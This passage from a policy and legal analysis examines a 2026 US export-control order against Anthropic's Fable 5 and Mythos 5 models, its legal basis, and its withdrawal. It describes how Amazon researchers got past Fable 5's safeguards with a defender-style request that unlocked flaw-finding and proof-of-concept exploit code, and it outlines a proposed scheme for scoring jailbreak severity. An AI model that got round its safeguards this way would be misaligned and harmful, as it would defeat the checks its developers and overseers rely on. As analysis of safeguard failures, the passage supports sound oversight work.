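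Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it, and that all of them had now lost access. The statement, as Bracy quotes it, names no hospital or company, and any pilot of Fable 5 was at a very early stage because the model had been on the market for only three days. The political effect abroad was probably larger than the practical one. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the order "a wake-up call" about depending on other countries for technology. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security.

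At that month's G7 summit, some allied governments tried to negotiate a scheme that would give trusted countries access to advanced American models. Researchers at the University of Surrey later recommended that countries secure such access through agreements between governments, because commercial contracts had not protected them. Europe and Canada were already trying to depend less on American technology. The European Commission had proposed a technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Canada had published its national AI strategy in the same week as the order. The shutdown did not prompt either plan, but it strengthened the case for both.

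Almost a week after the order, many Anthropic employees still had little idea why the government had acted, according to NDTV. The order also restricted foreign researchers in the way Rozenshtein had warned about. Anthropic's foreign staff could not use Fable 5 without a license while the company was building new safeguards for it.

### The partial release of June 26

Lutnick addressed the second letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had taken part in the talks. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations named in the letter's Annex A "and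 their foreign national employees". The letter also allowed Anthropic's own foreign staff to use the model.

A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions got access to Mythos, including many in the Fortune 500 (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Chatham House notes that all were American. Anthropic described them to the Washington Examiner as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (*US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026).

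With Annex A, Lutnick made access depend more on a user's employer than on their nationality. A French analyst at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but a bank in Paris still could not. This removed most of the difficulty of sorting users by nationality, because Anthropic only had to check whether an account belonged to a listed organization. The Diffusion Rule had a similar test based on a company's headquarters, but it accepted companies from allied countries.

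The list also affected Americans beyond what export law strictly required. An American company with only American staff had never needed a license to use Mythos 5 inside the United States, but in practice it now had to be on the list, because Anthropic restored access only to organizations the government had approved.

Fable 5 remained under export control, as did Mythos 5 for everyone not listed in Annex A. Lutnick wrote that these requirements would "remain in effect until further notice" and that he could change the list of approved organizations "at any time". He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in addressing the risks and mentioned a commitment to work with the government on release standards, but he did not elaborate. Axios noted that it was unclear how the company had resolved the original concerns.

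### The withdrawal and its terms

In the third letter, on June 30, Lutnick told Brown that a license was "no longer required" for either model (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He also announced the decision on X and attributed it to a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with people who should not have them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

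Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services worldwide on July 1 and said it would return the model to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Bove wrote that this reset the market to its state before the government stepped in, but that was true only of Fable 5. Mythos 5 had returned only to the approved American organizations. The other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, were still without access while Anthropic coordinated with the government, even though the company no longer needed a license to serve them.

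Lutnick based the withdrawal on three promises. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to cooperate with officials on safety standards and on the release of these and later models, and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The second promise is the broadest because it also covers future models.

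He also reserved the right to bring the license requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This sentence added nothing to the government's legal power, because BIS could have reimposed the requirement with a new letter anyway, but it linked the continued sale of Fable 5 to Anthropic's conduct over later models. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and customers had no protection either.

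Anthropic wrote in its June 30 post that, as its part of the settlement, it had trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported and that had prompted the June order. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, a figure that does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

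When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, the new classifier mainly changed which model handles such requests. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the new classifier seems unlikely to have fixed a serious weakness.

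The company also promised to give designated government partners early access to future models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". The partners would be able to test each model and its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. The company would tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it built in response, and hand over its threat reports before publishing them. It also offered dedicated research teams and computing power for joint work.

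Anthropic acknowledged that these commitments partly reflected existing work, including nearly two years of cooperation with the government on pre-release testing. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this early access did not prevent the June dispute. The two sides disagreed over how serious a particular jailbreak was, and more testing can settle such a disagreement only if they share a standard for judging the results.

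Anthropic proposed such a standard and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
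4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

A published prompt that let a beginner break into many kinds of systems on the first attempt would score high on all four criteria. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on capability gain if weaker models could do the same, as Anthropic maintains. Spencer Fane compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic's first outline had no formula for combining the criteria and no score at which a government should step in. Its most concrete promise was to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also promised to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

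### The terms after July

The public knows the government's terms mainly from the letter and Lutnick's statements. In mid-July Spencer Fane wrote that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remained undisclosed. Anthropic's own post gives more detail but omits most of what an outsider would need to check the commitments, including how many days of early access the company would give, how much computing power it would provide, and how quickly it would report a jailbreak.

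The next Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, offers some evidence of how the early access promise worked. Anthropic launched it on September 1, again only for approved Glasswing partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave the model to US organizations for testing before release but declined to give it to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before the June order. If that is accurate, Anthropic kept its promise of early access for American testers, but nothing in the published terms required it to exclude the British institute.

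## Whether remote use of a model counts as an export

Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only sent prompts to a server and received answers, yet Lutnick's letter of June 12 required a license to "export" the models to any foreign person. Anthropic complied and never tested in court whether ordinary use is an export. If it is not, most of the order had no legal basis, and only the restrictions on moving the weights and showing them to foreign staff would have been valid.

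### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one statute and one regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is the part of ECRA on "emerging and foundational technologies". The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), concerns foreign military intelligence.

Under Section 4817, as published on FindLaw, the president runs a process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how export controls would affect American developers, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The public must also get a chance to comment. The commerce secretary then controls the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The secretary may also impose interim controls, for example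 by telling a person that they need a license.

Congress therefore did authorize private letters, but only for technologies that had been through the first step, and it is doubtful that frontier models had. In 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public about controlling 14 broad fields, including artificial intelligence, but that was years before models like Fable 5 existed. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress asked whether the department had complied. The paragraph they cited, (b)(2)(B), instead requires the secretary, when deciding how strict a control should be, to take into account which countries already face restrictions and who would use the technology for what. A control that treats Canada like China shows little sign that the secretary did so, though "take into account" is not a demanding standard.

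An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But BIS had already issued ordinary regulations under the same section, for instance on chip design software in 2022, so the interim letter seems to be the new part.

Under *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. The regulation applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. It defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as work on weapons and other military items, but it also covers any use by a military-intelligence end user, such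 as Russia's GRU. The government would find the end-user provision easier to rely on.

A worldwide ban is hard to fit into a rule about ten or so countries. The government's best defense rests on the word "diversion", since anyone could open a Fable 5 account with an email address, and an account in Toronto could belong to the GRU. That argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which only approved organizations could use, and weaker still for Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for seeing a risk, but calls a license requirement for every foreign person "without precedent". Commerce has normally used such letters to restrict dealings with specific counterparties, as Just Security explains. The regulation's presumption of denial makes the mismatch plainer, since a French bank applying for a license would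 have faced the same presumption as a Russian spy agency.

Lutnick also did not make clear what item was controlled. Export law defines technology by the item it is needed for. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick named no such item, and that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Neither changes the definition of an export, so proof that the models were dangerous would not establish that using them remotely counts as an export.

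### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS has answered nearly the same question three times, in advisory opinions about cloud computing. In January 2009, it advised that a company renting out computing power is outside the EAR because the company "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. Such a company therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June.

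The second opinion, from 2011, dealt with a cloud provider's foreign IT administrators, who might be able to see controlled data that customers had stored. BIS concluded that the provider did not need a deemed export license for them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

The third opinion covers the case closest to remote use of an AI model. A company asked about online stores where customers run a program on the store's servers instead of downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS reasoned that a foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". This held even for encryption programs used by foreign governments. The lawyer DeButts (2014) wrote that the three opinions showed how software companies could serve customers abroad without needing export authorization.

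The opinions are not binding law. Each answers one company's question, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The 2014 opinion also includes the reservation that "there may be export of technology in this context". This matters more for AI than it did for online stores, because Fable 5 can return information the customer never had, while a cloud photo editor returns an altered version of the customer's own picture.

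The 2009 opinion contains another caveat that was largely missing from the June debate. The EAR restrict some services directly, even when nothing is exported. For example, an American company needs a license to provide a service that it knows will help someone build chemical weapons, and BIS said that this applied to cloud providers too. Since 2021 the same section, § 744.6, has also covered support for military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia and several other countries. Lutnick could have used it to bar Anthropic from serving the users he was worried about without calling their use an export, but it would not have supported a ban on everyone else.

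### What a user has to learn

For a foreign person inside the United States, the legal question is whether anyone "released" technology or source code to them. Under the BIS definition, inspecting an item counts as a release only if it "reveals" either one. BIS introduced this definition in a 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release. Someone chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or source code.

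The exclusion of object code from deemed exports supports the same conclusion. An engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the law does not treat that possibility as a release. Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model should be treated the same way.

Weights look a lot like object code, since computers run them and people can't read them. If a court classed them as object code, a developer could show them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco without a license. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both regard weights as technology. BIS did too in the Diffusion Rule, but the entry that classified them that way no longer exists.

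Other US rules explicitly restrict cloud services. For example, the Treasury Department's Russia sanctions cover certain "cloud-based services". Those sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), so Commerce cannot simply interpret the EAR the same way.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA next to exports, reexports and transfers, and defines it as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that the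 use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill's supporters said that existing law fell short. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Most speakers were concerned with rented chips, but one cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, also mentioned tools for offensive cyber operations. Critics of the June order could therefore argue that if Commerce already had this power, the House had no reason to vote on the bill.

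That argument is good but not conclusive. Courts give little weight to what a later Congress thinks an earlier one meant, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Some supporters were careful to say that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, used that word, as did the Senate sponsors in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a press release from Senator McCormick's office. BIS's long practice is stronger evidence than the bill, because it shows how the agency read its powers when nothing was at stake.

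The Senate has not passed the bill. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as referred to the Banking Committee, and it was still pending on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. BIS restricted rented chips in November without waiting for the bill, but its rule applies the license requirement to the chips in a data center, which are physical goods.

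### The case for calling it an export

Lutnick's order used a power in BIS's regulations, so it had to stay within their definition of an export, even though the definition in ECRA may be broader. Congress wrote in ECRA that "export" *includes* sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside it. The government could argue that "includes" introduces examples and leaves room for others, such as use over a network. But in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS explains that its own definitions show how far it has exercised its legal authority, which may extend further. BIS could have tried to change its definition by publishing a rule.

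Rozenshtein's suggestion that some answers are themselves controlled technology is a better argument. It fits the text of the regulations well, because a "written exchange" of technology with a foreign person counts as a release, and a prompt followed by a reply is a written exchange. It also fits the government's stated concern. Since 2022 the Commerce Control List has covered technology for developing "intrusion software", programs built to evade a computer's defenses, with an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities to those who can fix them. If Fable 5 explained to a user in Moscow how to build such a program, Anthropic would arguably have exported controlled technology, and BIS's 2014 remark about technology does not rule out that conclusion.

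But the argument covers only certain answers, not the model. Information outside the EAR's definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, and that includes most of what people ask for, such as cover letters and recipes. Rozenshtein recognizes this and thinks a ban on all foreign use would also need a finding that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter was about the models and never mentioned outputs, and that an answer nobody has asked for yet is at most potential access. The argument is also broader than the government seemed to want. It would apply equally to any other American model that can write the same answer, and none of those received a letter on June 12.

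Distillation supports a different claim, that giving access to a model gradually releases the model itself. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way, so it is harder for the company to call the danger imaginary. But distillation takes a huge number of answers, and the letter required a license for even the first. The copy is also a new model with different weights, and may have only some of the original's abilities. The concern would justify limits on bulk use, or a ban on particular developers, far better than a rule that stops ordinary users abroad from asking everyday questions.

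The government's strongest protection may be the courts' reluctance to overrule it. Judges seldom second-guess the executive on factual questions, such as whether Russian intelligence could get hold of a model, but they defer less on what a law means. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a judge would decide independently what "export" covers.

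Challengers would struggle to get a judge to decide whether remote use is an export, because ECRA exempts decisions made under it from ordinary court review. They are left to argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. It said the claim succeeds only if the agency acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute, so a company could lose even if it had the better reading of "export."

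### Four users

Suppose a developer in San Francisco runs a closed model on servers in the United States. An Indian researcher on a work visa handles the weights in the developer's office. A Brazilian tourist prompts the model from Los Angeles. A German programmer in Berlin calls it through the API. An American software company has built a product on the model, and its Canadian staff use that product from Ottawa.

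| User | If only handing over weights, code or know-how is an export | If controlled answers are exports too | If all use is an export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian researcher | The weights, to India | The weights and any controlled answers, to India | The weights and all use of the model, to India |
| Brazilian tourist | Nothing | Any controlled answers, to Brazil | The model, to Brazil |
| German programmer | Nothing | Any controlled answers, to Germany | The model, to Germany |
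| Canadian staff | Nothing | Any controlled answers, to Canada | The model, to Canada |

The researcher's case is the only one that nearly everyone considers an export, apart from the doubt about object code. But the export happens when she opens the weights. When she uses the chat page at her desk like any other customer, her legal position is the same as the tourist's.

Nothing leaves the country when the tourist uses the model, so the government has to show a release. Under the existing rules, it has a fair case if he gets detailed instructions for building intrusion software, but no case if he only asks for a restaurant recommendation.

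Sending controlled technology from California to Berlin is an ordinary export, so the programmer's case doesn't depend on the word "release". But to say that the model itself was sent to Berlin, the government must treat it as having left the country even though it stayed on an American server. If a cloud company runs the model in Frankfurt instead, someone exported the weights to Germany by copying them there before the programmer logged in.

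It is also unclear who the exporter would be in the case of the Canadian staff. The developer may send the model's answers to the software company's US servers, and the software company then passes them on to Ottawa. BIS reasoned in 2009 that a cloud customer, not the provider, gets the main benefit from sending its results abroad. By that reasoning, the American software company would be the exporter of any controlled answer. Lutnick's letter bound only Anthropic, so such a company had no duty under it but lost access to the model.

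The House bill would simplify all four cases. Each involves a foreign person who could be using a model over a network from somewhere other than the server's location. If the secretary found a serious enough risk, BIS could require a license for all of them without anyone having to decide what had been exported.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The fourth case closely resembles that of Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that has developers in Canada and sued the government on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

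Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what ECRA allowed, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", a term from IEEPA, in which Congress barred the president from using sanctions to stop the flow of things like books, films and news. Section 4817 of ECRA, which Lutnick cited, includes this protection by reference, though Harvard Law Review describes the protection as one the EAR lack. Under that section, the secretary "may not control" the export of any technology described in that part of IEEPA. This is the kind of specific prohibition that the Supreme Court asked for in *NRC v. Texas*, so it may have been Legion's most promising argument.

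A judge in the same court had accepted a similar argument in 2020, when he blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on the video app TikTok. But that case came under the ordinary law on court review, under which government actions are easier to challenge. Legion would also have had to explain why the protection covers text that a model has not yet written, since the Treasury Department has long applied it only to materials that exist at the time of the transaction. Because Lutnick had also cited § 744.22, the government could have said that that regulation alone was enough to support the order.

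No judge ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it regained access. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said there that the case "was never just about Legion" but about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. Legion might have kept the case alive by arguing that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement and that an 18-day order ends too soon for a court to review. But it had its model back and little reason to pay for a test case.

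### What the order left behind

The episode set no precedent that binds a court or another company. The letters applied only to Anthropic, and the last one ended the license requirement. The three cloud opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown, so a software company with foreign customers could still cite them.

The government has not given up its position either. Lutnick withdrew the requirement because he was satisfied about the risks, without conceding that he had lacked the power to impose it. His letter of June 26 exempted the foreign employees of approved companies, which made sense only if their use would otherwise have needed a license. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that single enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody ever proposed. This is only one letter,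 but it probably affects how developers behave. A company that gets a call from the Commerce Department now knows that a letter can take its best model off the market within hours, and that a court is unlikely to rule before the dispute is over.

Mayer Brown says the order can be read broadly, as BIS claiming power over foreigners' remote use of AI products in general, or narrowly, as a reaction only to what these two models could produce. The broad reading could extend to many other cloud services, especially security tools that find software flaws. The firm suggests that BIS could clarify its position by putting models above some technical threshold in 0Y521, a temporary category of the Commerce Control List. BIS used that category in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. With a listing, every developer would know which models the government considers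 sensitive, and the controls would apply to Anthropic's competitors as well. But BIS would still need a new definition of "export" or "release", or the power the House bill would give it, before it could clearly require a license for prompts sent from abroad.

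## The reasons given for the June order, set against the decisions made

The only risk Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named in his June 12 letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Officials and advisers later gave other reasons in a post on X, anonymous briefings and testimony to Congress. These reasons would not all have led to the same order. Some concerned a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, others the organizations that had access to Mythos, and others Anthropic's attitude.

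### The government's account

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and was formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the reasons for the order on June 13. He wrote on X that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the export control after he refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, according to the post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*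 (2026).

Anthropic confirmed on June 30 that the partner was Amazon. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports instead that Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems with Fable 5 before Jassy called.

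Officials then asked the NSA to help review the finding. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), the agency believed that someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. A White House official told Politico that they felt they had "proof". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports a stronger claim from officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

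On the evening of the order, an official gave a different reason. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Improving Fable 5's safeguards could not have met that condition.

News outlets also reported a suspicion about China, but in two versions. Fortune, citing Semafor, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. In Tom's Hardware's version, also citing Semafor, the suspicion was that the group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share, but if they had raised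 the suspicion, Anthropic could have searched for the group in its Fable 5 customer data, which it kept for 30 days to investigate misuse.

### What the bypass made possible

Anthropic replied on the night of the order that the technique had found a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The company distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one behavior, from a universal one, which unblocks a class of harmful behavior. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow ones.

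By June 30, Anthropic had run other models on the cases in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested on that case could do the same, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert to whom it chose to show the Amazon paper, agrees with the company. Moussouris founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She describes the paper's experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They got past a refusal with the kind of request that defenders make every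 day, then needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts. Moussouris argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a slightly more worrying description in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They said the company was troubled that Fable 5 would write "proofs of concept", short programs that show that a flaw is real. Security teams use them to understand and fix a problem, but an attacker can use them as a starting point.

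Researchers who test whether a model can find flaws usually pick code whose flaws they already know, because otherwise they can't check the answers. So the fact that these flaws were "previously known" doesn't show whether the same technique would find new flaws in a bank's software.

The NSA and Anthropic may have answered different questions, and both answers can be right. The NSA considered whether someone could get around the safeguards, while Anthropic considered whether Amazon had obtained anything dangerous by doing so. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a complete bypass would give anyone with a Fable 5 account abilities that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. GPT-5.5 has no equivalent of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. The danger therefore depends on whether the narrow bypass could be a first step to a complete one. Officials told Fox Business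 that testers had already achieved a complete bypass, but offered no details.

A group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, asked the government on June 14 to lift the order. Their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which had 126 signatures by SC Media's count, says that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and writing exploits, but "not uniquely good". The signers argued that any model that writes secure code must be able to judge whether code is insecure. If the government was going to regulate models, they wanted rules based on scientific evaluation, made through a democratic process, enforced fairly with time to fix problems, and no stricter than public safety required.

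The same article quotes two critics of the letter. Zack Korman, who cofounded an AI security startup, said its statements "contradict each other". Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, criticized some signers for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. The signers make a convincing case about what Amazon demonstrated, but a much less convincing one about Mythos 5, which Anthropic's own June 30 post describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

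### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Senior officials, including Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, met on the morning of June 12 and then tried to reach Amodei. Officials told Politico they heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said the officials first asked for him around noon, Anthropic offered other executives in the meantime, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes. He then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials and argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the risk they feared. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Politico's account in Fortune.

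A senior official described the afternoon as "begging them for hours to work with us", according to Politico, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People on Anthropic's side remember the 90-minute deadline and being given no details of the problem, which doesn't contradict the official's account.

Amodei almost certainly declined to withdraw Fable 5. Officials say so, and in a public statement that evening, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model. Sources disagree about whether he also refused to fix the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the company's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

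Anthropic probably could not have fixed the model completely that afternoon, since it did not announce its new classifier until 18 days later. Sacks described a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, but this was in practice a demand to withdraw it unless officials would have accepted a promise to fix it later. The accounts do not establish whether Amodei offered such a promise.

An administration official also complained to Axios that Anthropic "knew a jailbreak could happen" and released the model anyway. This is true but proves little, because Anthropic had said so publicly at launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials had accepted the same general risk three days earlier.

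### How the order fits the reasons

Lutnick worried about the military intelligence services of a few countries, but the order also covered Canadians, Germans and Anthropic's own foreign staff, which raises a separate legal problem. A ban on only those few countries would have achieved little in practice. Anthropic already blocked access from China, so a Chinese intelligence officer using Fable 5 would have been hiding their location anyway. But the same officer could also pretend to be American, and the order let Anthropic keep serving Americans.

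The exemption for Americans is even harder to reconcile with the jailbreak. A criminal in Ohio could use the bypass as easily as one in Moscow, and restricting access by nationality does not fix the flaw. The order makes more sense if its purpose was to take Fable 5 off the market for everyone, including Americans, and officials used export law because Congress had given them no clear power to recall a model. They had first asked Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials decided to prevent companies and individuals from using the tool, and that Trump signed off soon afterward.

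The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the partners who used Mythos 5 already had access to its hacking capabilities by design, so the bypass gave them no new capabilities.

An earlier dispute fits the decisions better. In the weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them foreign, that were to get access to Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to Axios, the administration first threatened export controls over this dispute,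 about two weeks before it imposed them. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off the South Korean company without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On June 26, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to listed American organizations but kept foreign ones out. This is what one would expect if officials' concern was the partner list.

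The government did not impose the same controls on rival models. According to Fortune, an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the level of Mythos, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. This distinction is coherent if the danger was a complete bypass, but not if it was the ability Amazon demonstrated, which GPT-5.5 and a downloadable Chinese model also had. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the rule of law requires the government to treat like cases alike, so officials who believed their own reasoning should have sent letters to other labs. Officials did ask OpenAI two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6 at first, but without an export order.

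Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global reported him as saying that the order had needed no interagency review, but his quoted words are less definite. He said that for such letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for licenses. Bessent, Cairncross and the NSA, all outside BIS, took part in the decision, but a formal review would have required the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to give a view on the order's breadth.

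When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's role, Kessler would not confirm it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official assessment of the risk of letting the model spread. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Relying on CAISI is awkward for the government because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI found even the old safeguards extremely strong. CAISI could still have thought the model too dangerous to spread, since even a very strong safeguard may not be enough for a sufficiently capable model.

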